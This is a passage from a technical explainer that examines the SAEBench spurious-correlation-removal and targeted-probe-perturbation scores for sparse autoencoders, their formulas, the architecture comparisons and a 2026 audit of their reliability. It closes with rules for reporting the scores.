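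When *SAEBench* ablates features for SCR or TPP, it adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back afterwards, as SHIFT does. Any gender information that the SAE has missed therefore stays in the activations and rightly lowers the SCR score.

### A probe with something to remove

The biased probe has to use both signals for the score to be meaningful. If it ignored gender, its profession accuracy would already match the oracle's, and the numerator and denominator would both be close to zero. Karvonen and colleagues therefore chose pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 on both the intended signal and the cue.

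The two accuracies trade off against each other because they add up to *a* + ½ (see the first section), where *a* is the accuracy on the groups seen in training. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, their average is at most 75%. A probe at this limit could rely only on profession (100% accuracy on profession and 50% on gender), only on gender (50% and 100%), or on any mix of the two.

How much the probe relies on gender depends on training details unrelated to the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, a large batch size (the number of examples the probe sees before each update of its weights) produced a probe that predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of signals, and the team settled on 16. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary. Batch size may matter because it changes the number of updates. With 4,000 texts and five passes through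 them, batches of 16 give 1,250 updates, but batches of 500 give only 40, which may be too few for the probe to learn more than the strongest signal.

Even with small batches, Gemma's probes relied mostly on profession. Ablating gender features could not have improved them much, so the team instead ablated profession features to improve accuracy on gender. The table shows the best result from any SAE. The last column again assumes an oracle accuracy of 0.95, for illustration.

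| Model | Professions | Removed | Measured | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | Profession | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | Profession | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | Gender | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | Gender | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

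The reversed version still tests whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but nobody would want a biography classifier that ignores profession. Removing profession also differs from removing gender, because a few pronouns and titles carry much of the gender signal, while nursing shows up in a wide range of words. The Pythia and Gemma scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Each figure is also the maximum over a collection of SAEs, so a typical SAE would do worse, and the best SAE's lead may be partly luck.

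*SAEBench* averages the score over eight tasks so that it doesn't depend on one pair of professions. Four tasks use biographies and pair professor with nurse, architect with journalist, surgeon with psychologist, and attorney with teacher. The other four use Amazon reviews, where the intended signal is the type of product and the cue is whether the reviewer liked it. These pair books with CDs, software with electronics, pet supplies with office products, and industrial goods with toys. In an ambiguous set, for example, all the book reviews might be favourable and all the CD reviews unfavourable.

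Marks had suggested the Amazon reviews as a test of whether SHIFT can beat word deletion on a harder cue. A list of favourable words would be much longer than a list of pronouns, and simple deletion would fail on phrases such as "not great". In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues said that their main findings held on this dataset, but they didn't run a deletion baseline. They also used the dataset only with Gemma, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at recognising the type of product. Ablating SAE features can therefore remove some of the opinion signal from a probe, but it is still unknown whether this works better than editing the text.

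### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Few datasets have two sets of labels that can be made to coincide. TPP needs only one set with several classes, such as professions. It has four steps:

1. For each class, train a probe to distinguish texts in that class from a random mixture of the others.
2. For each class, find the *N* features with the highest attribution scores for its probe.
3. Ablate one class's features and measure the accuracy of every probe, then repeat for each of the other classes.
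4. Compare the harm to the class's own probe with the harm to the rest.

An SAE scores well if ablating its accountant features makes the accountant probe much less accurate without affecting the dentist probe. This procedure involves no spurious correlation and doesn't improve any classifier.

SCR ranks features by the absolute value of the attribution score, because features for "he" and "she" both carry the gender cue. TPP keeps the sign, because only features that raise the logit for "accountant" count as accountant features.

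In *SAEBench*, the classes are five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, and filmmaker) and five product categories (toys and games, phones and accessories, industrial goods, musical instruments, and electronics). Each group gives 5 measurements of intended harm and 20 of side effects.

Let *A<sub>j</sub>* be the accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and *A<sub>i,j</sub>* its accuracy after ablating the features for class *i*. The change in accuracy is Δ<sub>i,j</sub> = *A<sub>i,j</sub>* − *A<sub>j</sub>*. In the 2024 paper, the score is the largest change in a class's own probe minus the largest change in any other class's probe:

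$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \max_{i} \Delta_{i,i} - \max_{i\neq j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

*SAEBench* has averages in place of the maxima. For *m* classes, this gives

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \Delta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} \Delta_{i,j}$$

Both versions have a sign problem. Ablation usually lowers accuracy, so Δ<sub>i,j</sub> is negative, and an SAE that works exactly as it should gets a negative score, even though both papers treat higher scores as better. Defining each difference as the fall in accuracy, *A<sub>j</sub>* − *A<sub>i,j</sub>*, gives it the intended sign.

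Published results follow this second convention. A results file on Hugging Face for a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B gives an intended effect of 0.079 and a total score of 0.060 for ablating two features per class. The probes for the other classes must therefore have lost 0.019 on average.

Take an invented example with three classes, and suppose that every probe starts at 0.95. Ablating the accountant features lowers the accountant probe to 0.70, a fall of 0.25. The dentist probe falls by 0.02 and the filmmaker probe by 0.01. With averages, the score for this one class is

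$$0.25 - \frac{0.02 + 0.01}{2} = 0.235$$

The full score requires the same measurement for the other two classes. The table gives the falls in accuracy.

| Features ablated | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Dentist | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Filmmaker | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

This SAE handles accountants and dentists well but has no good features for filmmakers. The average intended fall is 0.16 and the average side effect is 0.02, so the score is 0.14. With maxima, the score would be 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, because the result for the best class does not reflect the failure on filmmakers. The 2024 formula, taken literally with its printed signs, would give −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02. The maximum of several negative numbers is the one closest to zero, so this score would be based on the SAE's least effective set of features.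 The sensible version uses averages, which include every measurement.

TPP scores are on a different scale from SCR scores. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has lost all its information still gets about 50% right. A probe that starts at 95% accuracy can lose only about 45 points, so even an excellent SAE would score around 0.45.

*SAEBench* presents ablation to zero as a strict test of completeness, since a concept's influence disappears only if someone has found all of its features. That argument suits SCR better than TPP. Suppose a probe has a constant of −2, and accountant features add 5 to the logit for accountants and nothing for others. Accountants then have a logit of 3 and everyone else has −2. Ablating features worth 3.5 of the 5 leaves accountants at −0.5, so the probe classifies everyone as a non-accountant and its accuracy falls to 50%. But 30% of the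 signal remains, and a cut-off of −1 would separate the classes perfectly. A shifted cut-off can therefore lower an SAE's SCR score and raise its TPP score.

### Which SAEs score best

The SAEs in these comparisons differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. A standard (ReLU) SAE is trained with a penalty on the total strength of its features. TopK fixes the number of active features on each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold.

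In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues compared standard, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating up to 50 features. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outperformed standard SAEs on both scores. On SCR, both did best with an L0 between 20 and 100. Scores rose on average during training, which the team treated as a check that the metrics measured something real.

Only the TopK result comes from a controlled comparison. The team trained the TopK and standard SAEs themselves on 200 million tokens each, but took the JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. In their December 2024 post releasing the beta version of *SAEBench*, they warned that the Gemma Scope SAEs differed in training data and number of training tokens. They added that many features in their own standard SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated.

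The final version of *SAEBench* compared seven types of SAE, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and a range of L0 values. It also improved the training of the standard SAEs. These still came last on SCR and TPP, so dead features don't account for the whole gap. In the beta version, standard SAEs had seemed to suffer less from feature absorption than the newer types, but after the improvement they suffered the most. A ranking of architectures can therefore depend on how well each one was trained.

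The **Matryoshka SAE** was the best type in the final version. It has nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest dictionary can represent only broad concepts, and the larger ones add detail. A pig feature in an outer dictionary is then less likely to take over part of a mammal feature in an inner one, because the inner dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the pig feature.

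With 65,000 features and *N* = 20, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest SCR and TPP scores on Gemma-2-2B in the usual range of L0, from about 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical SAEs on SCR and absorption, but these SAEs were slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at reconstruction. The strongest argument for the benchmark is that a developer who compared only reconstruction and L0 would have rejected the type that separates concepts best.

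The advantage often disappears when L0 is above 200, and on SCR it doesn't appear at all for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for these scores to work well, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma for that reason. They may be right, but the SHIFT experiments found strong signals for both gender and profession in Pythia-70M, which is even smaller. The main comparison also covers only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the advantage could be partly specific to that layer and model.

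SCR and TPP are highest at different levels of sparsity. SCR usually peaks at an L0 between 20 and 200, while TPP tends to rise with L0 and is highest above 400. The team found this confusing, since both scores are supposed to measure how well an SAE separates concepts. They hypothesize that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one feature, but this should lower SCR as well. Shifted cut-offs might also contribute. SAEs with a high L0 have more features that are active on most texts, and ablating those features moves the logit for every text, which can raise TPP and lower SCR.

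### Larger dictionaries and the choice of *N*

For most types of SAE, the SCR score fell as the dictionary grew, although one would expect a larger dictionary to have more precise features and therefore higher scores. SCR and TPP scores also fell as dictionary size increased in Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million features.

A likely cause is feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE represents most of the gender signal with 20 features. A larger one might have separate features for "she" at the start of a sentence, "she" after a comma, and other contexts, and need 80 features to represent the same signal. If these 80 contribute equally, ablating 20 features removes all of that signal from the small SAE but only a quarter of it from the large one.

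To test whether the fixed budget caused this result, the team repeated the measurement with *N* from 5 to 500. Larger dictionaries of most types still did worse. In the December post, which had no Matryoshka SAEs, wider dictionaries showed no clear advantage even when each SAE could use its best *N* up to 500. A bigger budget therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, and some of the signal may lie in features that absorption has mixed with other concepts.

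*SAEBench* says in its main text that Matryoshka SAEs are the only type that improves with size on measures of disentanglement. But according to the caption of a more detailed SCR chart, standard SAEs also improved, though from the lowest scores of any type. It is safer to conclude that only Matryoshka SAEs both scored well and improved with size.

Most of the published comparisons use *N* = 20, which the team chose as a practical number for a person to inspect. The ranking of architectures stays about the same for *N* between 5 and 50 but does not hold at 500. In 2024, they had instead increased *N* until the SAEs' scores differed significantly. That makes it easier to tell SAEs apart, but the size of the differences then partly reflects the choice of *N*. They called how best to choose *N* an open problem.

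A score based on 20 features also uses very little of an SAE. Eight SCR tasks with 20 features each involve at most 160 features, about 0.25% of a 65,000-feature dictionary. The team acknowledges that supervised scores can cover only concepts with reliable labels.

### Dropping the judge

SHIFT requires a person to interpret features. The 2024 version of the scores used a language model instead, but its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. *SAEBench* uses neither a person nor a language model to judge features.

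The main justification for leaving out the language model's filter is a 2024 finding that scores with and without it were correlated across SAEs, at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. The December post cites the SCR result and adds that leaving out the judge avoids its cost and possible biases. The published version of *SAEBench* gives a more direct reason, that both people and a language model had found the automatically chosen features interpretable and relevant, but it has no figures for this.

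Correlations of this size support using the simpler scores for rough comparisons. With a correlation of 0.81, a linear fit on one set of scores accounts for about 66% of the variance in the other, and with 0.88 it accounts for 77%. The remaining variance could easily change the order of two similar SAEs. A correlation also doesn't show whether the two sets of scores are at the same level. It would still be perfect if the judge's filter had halved every SAE's score.

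An untrained standard SAE with random weights scored relatively well on the simpler version of TPP, which omits the judge. Its L0 was about 9,000, while Gemma's activation vectors have only 2,304 coordinates. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the score to these dense activations. With thousands of random directions available, the formula can pick some that happen to line up with the accountant probe, and ablating them moves that probe's logit far more than the others'. Such features are useless for SHIFT because they have no interpretable meaning. The two versions of the score began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser.

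*SAEBench* measures interpretability separately from SCR. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then uses that description to predict which texts in a new set of 14 will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features that are not dead. In a dictionary of 65,000 features, a random sample of 1,000 would contain on average 0.3 of the 20 gender features that SCR ablates. An SAE can therefore score well on both SCR and interpretability even if the features that matter for a debiasing task are hard to interpret.

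In exchange, the scores are quick to compute. According to PyPI's *SAE Bench* page, on a single consumer graphics card SCR takes about six minutes per SAE and TPP about two, after a setup of 22 minutes for SCR and five for TPP. SHIFT's human judges could not have read the features of 200 SAEs. The page still lists both scores, and it advises developers to compare SAEs at several sparsity levels, because many of the suite's scores depend strongly on L0.

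### Baselines in *SAEBench*

The published version of *SAEBench* acknowledges that "baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark tasks", a statement missing from the same passage in the March 2025 preprint. The team kept these tasks to cover a wide range of criteria and pointed to an appendix for details.

That appendix describes two comparisons but doesn't list the tasks on which SAEs lose. One comparison is with a supervised method for RAVEL, the fact-swapping task, which here covers Nobel Prize winners as well as cities. Like DAS, the method learns directions from labelled examples, and it also learns a mask for choosing among them. It scores 0.87. The team calls this method a skyline. They trained it for ten passes through the data, compared with two for the masks that select SAE features, because it has more parameters. This result agrees with the earlier benchmark by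 Mueller and colleagues, in which learned directions also did better than SAE features on RAVEL.

The other comparison treats principal components as if they were SAE features. The team computed them from 200 million of the language model's activations. There are only as many components as activation coordinates, nearly all of them are active on every token, and together they reconstruct the activations perfectly. The charts for every score include principal components, but the text gives no SCR or TPP figures for them.

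The PCA baseline has one advantage over SAEs that the team doesn't discuss. Its reconstruction adds the components to the average activation vector, so setting a component to zero returns it to its average over general text, whereas setting an SAE feature to zero turns it off. Zeroing a PCA component is therefore close to mean-ablation, which should move the probe's cut-off less and could raise the baseline's SCR score for reasons unrelated to separating concepts.

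SAEs do outperform the alternatives in some of the comparisons that the paper describes in words. When a classifier could use only a single unit, every SAE did significantly better than individual coordinates of the residual stream, which reached an accuracy of 0.65. The SAEs' lead over principal components grew when the classifier could use five units. SAE features were also easier to describe than principal components, residual stream coordinates or MLP neurons. Unlike SCR and TPP, these comparisons measure how well concepts can be detected and described, not how well they can be removed.

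SCR lacks the most natural baseline, which is to remove gender information without an SAE. The procedure already trains a gender probe to choose features, so one could remove the probe's direction from each activation vector, using the same subtraction as CAFT. LEACE would be a stronger version of the same idea. If either method reached an SCR score near 1, an SAE with a score of 0.6 would be a poor tool for someone who has gender labels, even if it were the best SAE in the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues said in 2024 that they wanted only to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on existing methods of concept erasure. That is a legitimate aim, but it means that SCR can rank SAEs without showing that any of them is worth training for this purpose.

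For a last baseline, the team trained TopK SAEs on activations from Pythia-1B and from a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on SCR, as one would hope, but the SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP.

Karvonen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that TPP is a poor test, because they designed it to compare SAEs on a single model, and probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy. In a related test, probes reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. A probe at 84% has less room to fall before it reaches 50%, which should reduce its TPP score. But more texts probably lie close to its cut-off, where a small change in the logit can reverse the answer, and this would raise the score. Dividing each fall by the largest possible fall, as SCR does with its gains, would correct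 for the first effect but not the second.

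## How far the two scores can be trusted

An audit from May 2026 raised more serious doubts about both scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the scores in *SAEBench* and concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin co-authored *SAEBench* and helped write its absorption score.

In the audit, Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly to measure noise, tracked the scores while SAEs were training, and compared the scores with true quality on artificial data. TPP does badly on all three tests, and so does SCR when *N*, the number of ablated features, is large. With *N* around 10, SCR does better than Chanin's verdict suggests.

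### Five runs on one SAE

For the first test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a public Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between the runs is measurement noise. A developer could easily miss this noise because Karvonen and colleagues required every score in *SAEBench* to be deterministic, so repeating a run with the same seed should give the same number.

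If one score has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin used the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, for which the 95% multiplier is 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The table gives the average scores and a threshold for comparing two SAEs. If two SAEs are equally good and each is scored once, their scores should differ by more than the threshold only about 5% of the time. Chanin published the thresholds for SCR at *N* = 10 and 500 and for TPP at *N* = 50 and 500, and the others follow from the formula.

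| *N* | SCR average | SCR threshold | TPP average | TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.063 | 0.157 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

At *N* = 20, the setting for most of the published comparisons, the TPP threshold is larger than the score, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high as this one for the difference to be detectable from a single run of each. SCR is much steadier. *SAEBench* reports a 30–40% advantage for hierarchical SAEs, which would be at least 0.08 on an SCR score of 0.263, well above the threshold of 0.031.

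Chanin repeated the test on three other public SAEs and advises treating the thresholds as a rule of thumb, because the standard deviation varies by up to about a factor of two between SAEs. That holds for SCR at *N* = 10, but the standard deviation of TPP varies more. At *N* = 50, it is 0.021 and 0.025 on the two Gemma SAEs, 0.006 on the GPT-2 small SAE and 0.003 on the Llama-3.1-8B SAE. Much of TPP's noise may therefore be specific to Gemma-2-2B, the model that most of these comparisons use.

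Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With *S* runs of each SAE, the formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

which gives about 2.3*s* for three runs and 1.5*s* for five. The paper states 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which are too low by its own formula. The difference matters for close comparisons. At *N* = 50, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features averages 0.138 on TPP, against 0.094 for the one with 65,000. The gap of 0.044 is about half of what two single runs would need, but it exceeds the five-run threshold of 0.034.

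These thresholds may be too strict for comparing SAEs scored in the same session. *SAEBench* can train its probes once, during setup, and reuse them for every SAE. If one seed produces a probe that relies unusually heavily on gender, the scores of all the SAEs may rise or fall together, and some of the noise would cancel in a comparison. Chanin used the same five seeds for every SAE but reports only averages and standard deviations, so the size of this effect is unknown. However, a ranking based on one shared probe might change with a different probe.

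### Scores that fall during training

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues checked that both scores rise on average as an SAE trains. Chanin applied the same check to longer training runs. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, each on 1.5 billion tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, saved 28 snapshots of each, and fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens.

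With *N* = 50 or more, both scores fell on all four SAEs. With *N* = 10, TPP rose slightly on all four, while SCR fell on the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens the line covers, the steeper decline totals 0.091, about three times the single-run threshold. Chanin writes in the discussion that SCR declines at *N* = 10, but it fell on only two of the four SAEs.

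The 2024 experiment differed in almost every respect that could matter:

| | 2024 experiment | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Part of training examined | From the untrained SAE onwards | After the first 100 million tokens |
| Features ablated | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Types of SAE | Standard and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Language model as judge | Yes, in the main results | No |
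| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |

The two results need not conflict. In 2024, the SAEs reached an average of 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million tokens. Chanin's trend lines leave out all of these tokens, so a score could rise steeply at first and then slowly decline. *SAEBench* falls between the two, because many of its scores reached most of their final value by 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, then improved slowly. Nobody has varied the length of training, *N* and the type of SAE separately, so it is unclear which of them explains the decline.

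Chanin writes that the decline at *N* = 500 implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The audit does not test this, because the analysis of training leaves out the untrained snapshots. The audit does show that an SAE can score lower after a billion training tokens than after a hundred million.

The only direct evidence of an untrained SAE doing well is the 2024 anomaly on TPP without the judge, which involved a random SAE with an L0 of about 9,000. Chanin raised a random SAE's threshold until its L0 was about 125, matching the trained SAE used for comparison. The random SAE then scored 0.002 on TPP and −0.002 on SCR, both at *N* = 10. The anomaly therefore seems to come from dense activations, and a developer can avoid it by checking L0.

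SCR may have declined at *N* = 10 because longer training increased feature absorption, which a good test of how well an SAE isolates concepts should detect. This would explain why the decline occurred on BatchTopK SAEs but not on Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries discourage absorption. But the RAVEL score, which also measures how well an SAE separates concepts, rose throughout training on all four SAEs, and absorption would not easily explain why SCR also fell on the Matryoshka SAEs when *N* was 50 or more. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, which could have tested the absorption explanation.

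### SAEs whose true quality is known

Neither of the first two tests shows which SAEs are really better, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. For the third test, Chanin therefore used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), whose generator has 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. For each activation, the generator randomly selects which features are active and adds up their directions, each multiplied by a strength. Some features are active more often than others, and some can be active only when a parent feature is, as a feature for golden retrievers would be active only when the feature for dogs is.

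Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five architectures at seven levels of L0 from 15 to 45. Each SAE has 4,096 features, so it cannot represent everything, and Chanin assumes that it learns roughly the 4,096 most common true features. Two measures give its true quality. The first pairs the SAE's directions with the true ones so that they match as closely as possible overall, and averages the cosine similarity over the pairs:

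$$\text{direction match} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j} |v_j \cdot d_{m(j)}|$$

Here *v<sub>j</sub>* is an SAE direction and *d<sub>m(j)</sub>* is the true direction paired with it. The second measure, which we call the firing match, is the F1 score for how well the times each SAE feature is active match the times its true counterpart is active. An SAE feature that points in the right direction but is active too often scores high on the first measure and low on the second.

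Four more SAEs serve as controls. Two have random weights, and one of these also has a threshold that gives it a normal L0. The third is a trained SAE with its directions shuffled among its features. The fourth is an oracle with the first 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths.

The SCR tasks imitate the biographies. The intended signal and the spurious cue are each defined as the presence of a single true feature, or of either of two true features. The biased probe learns from data in which the signal and the cue always occur together. For TPP, each class is a group of four features with the same parent. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and true quality over the 35 trained SAEs, where +1 means that ranking the SAEs by the score gives the correct order and −1 means that it gives the reverse order.

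| Score | *N* | Direction match | Firing match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAE to learn | 500 | +0.71 | +0.25 |

SCR does reasonably well at *N* = 10, but its correlation with the direction match is −0.31 at *N* = 50, which *SAEBench* treats as a reasonable setting. At *N* = 500, better SAEs clearly tend to score lower. By comparison, Chanin prefers sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few SAE features. Its correlations with the direction match are between +0.48 and +0.87 when the SAE should have learned the features involved.

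TPP at *N* = 10 is uncorrelated with the direction match and has a strong negative correlation with the firing match. Its correlation with the direction match improves at larger *N*, where the scores on real SAEs fell during training. TPP also tracks quality better on features the SAEs should not have learned than on those they should have, so it is doubtful that it measures what its designers intended.

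Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the generator that changed how often features are active or how much their strengths vary. The correlation between SCR at *N* = 10 and the direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin argues that this swing is too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so swapping two of them in a ranking can change the rank correlation a lot. Even if SCR had no relation to quality, correlations over five SAEs would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variants are therefore weak evidence that SCR is fragile.

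TPP did better on these variants, where its correlations with the direction match were between +0.65 and +0.77, compared with +0.18 on the original generator. These figures include the controls, which are easy to rank, but they suggest that TPP's failure depends partly on the artificial data.

### Why a worse SAE can score higher

At *N* = 10, the perfect oracle scores lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although none of these has a direction match above 0.79. Chanin does not explain this or the reversal at large *N*. A likely reason is that *N* is fixed, while a better SAE needs fewer features to represent the cue.

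An invented example shows how this could happen. A biased probe predicts "nurse" when its logit is positive. It adds 3 to the logit for women and subtracts 3 for men, then adds 1.5 for nurses and subtracts 1.5 for professors. Gender outweighs profession, so the probe gets every male nurse and female professor wrong and is 50% accurate. A precise SAE represents gender with 10 features and profession with 20, while a diffuse SAE spreads the same signals over 100 and 200. In both SAEs, features for the same signal contribute equally, and the ranking puts all the gender features before the profession features.

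| Features ablated | SAE | Gender left | Profession left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Precise | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 10 | Diffuse | 2.7 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 100 | Precise | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | Diffuse | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |

The precise SAE scores higher with 10 ablations but lower with 100, because it has only ten gender features and the procedure must still ablate 90 others. In a real dictionary, thousands of unrelated features could fill those 90 places, many of them with small scores that arise from chance differences between the texts. The profession signal would then fade gradually instead of disappearing. Ablating unrelated features can also move the probe's cut-off.

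This would explain the oracle's result. The cue in the artificial data consists of one or two features, so ablating ten is at least five times as many as needed. Gender in biographies involves many words and probably many features, so a larger *N* should do less damage there. The artificial data may therefore exaggerate the problem for *N* between 10 and 50.

The repeated runs on real SAEs show a similar pattern. The table gives the average SCR score of the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

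| *N* | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The smaller SAE peaks at *N* = 50 and then declines, while the larger one keeps improving up to *N* = 100 and ends ahead. Its final lead of 0.049 is only just above the five-run threshold of 0.044. The explanation predicts this pattern if the smaller dictionary represents the cue with fewer features, as feature splitting would suggest. Nobody knows which SAE is better, but their order clearly depends on *N*.

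The same idea could explain why SCR at large *N* falls during training, if training concentrates the cue in fewer features. It does not explain why TPP's correlation with the direction match on artificial data rises with *N*.

### What the scores can detect

Despite these faults, SCR and TPP measure something that most other scores don't. Chanin shuffled the directions of the 16,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE. Afterwards, the nursing feature is still active on "nurse", but its direction might belong to a feature for football. Ablating it would then remove football from the activations and leave nursing in place, so the SAE would be useless for SHIFT. The table also includes the random SAE with the same L0.

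| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR, *N* = 10 | TPP, *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the features' activity, so they cannot detect the shuffling. SCR drops to zero, and TPP seems to as well. Chanin counts both as clear passes, but the TPP gap between the original and shuffled SAEs is 0.042, slightly below the 0.048 that the formula above requires for three runs of each. That threshold reflects a spread of 0.029 in the original SAE's TPP score over three runs. The SCR gap is 0.210, far above its threshold of about 0.07.

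SCR with a small *N* can also distinguish SAEs that differ a lot. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs in the long training runs by the fluctuation between snapshots of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuation. SCR's ratio is 3.5 to 3.9 for *N* up to 20, and about 1.5 for *N* of 50 or more. Automated interpretability, which Chanin recommends reporting, has a ratio of 1.8. The best score of this kind is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, which has a ratio of 5.4 to 6.6. Reconstruction error reaches 14.2.

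Chanin's recommendation to drop SCR therefore seems too broad to me. The case against it is strong for *N* of 50 or more. At *N* = 10, SCR detected the broken SAEs, agreed fairly well with true quality on the artificial data, and was moderately noisy. The oracle's poor result and the decline on two SAEs still count against it. I see no TPP setting that passes all three tests.

Neither score is useful for fine-tuning a design. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, which varied in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, and repeated each with three random seeds. The design accounted for only 9% of the variance in SCR at *N* = 10 and 10% in TPP. The rest came from the training seed and from fluctuation between snapshots. On both scores, the highest-scoring design was different for each seed, although that would happen by chance 38% of the time. The four designs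 may separate concepts equally well, but a developer who trained each one once would still have seen one score highest.

A replacement for SCR would have to test interventions, as SCR does. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing is the most reliable score in the audit, but it gave the original and shuffled SAEs the same result. The best candidate is RAVEL's main score, which has very little noise, rose during training and differed between the original and shuffled SAEs. However, its implementation in *SAEBench* works only with Gemma-2-2B. RAVEL also swaps facts between prompts, which is less like SHIFT than ablating a cue is.

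### A recent paper that reports SCR

Researchers still use SCR to support new SAE designs, such as the one in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). An SAE has one vector that detects each feature and another that writes it back, and this design fixes their dot product at 1 during training. The paper appeared at about the same time as the audit, so it could hardly have taken the audit into account.

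On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung's SAEs had higher SCR scores than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher for L0 up to about 110, and theirs led by a growing margin above that. A higher L0 means that more features are active, so the benefit on Gemma-2-2B grew as the SAE became less selective about which features it activates, which is the opposite of what Brzozowski and Chung suggest.

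The section on SCR doesn't state *N* or the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the small lead of ordinary training on Gemma is larger than the noise, or whether the larger lead at high L0 would remain with a different *N*. The result on Pythia-160M needs extra caution because *SAEBench* found that SCR behaved differently on that model. The paper reporting these scores also gives evidence for the method that does not depend on SCR, including better reconstruction and far fewer features that never activate.

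### Rules for reading and reporting a score

Karvonen and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that SCR and TPP should serve only as additional evidence within a broader set of tests. For anyone who uses them, the audit supports some more specific rules:

1. State *N*, and report SCR at several values from 5 to 20. If the order of the SAEs changes within that range, treat the comparison as undecided. Don't base a conclusion on *N* = 50 or more.
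2. Run each evaluation with at least three seeds and report the spread. With three runs of each SAE, a difference should exceed about 2.3 standard deviations of a single run. For a published comparison on Gemma with one run per SAE, treat a gap of less than about 0.03 in SCR at *N* = 10 as a tie.
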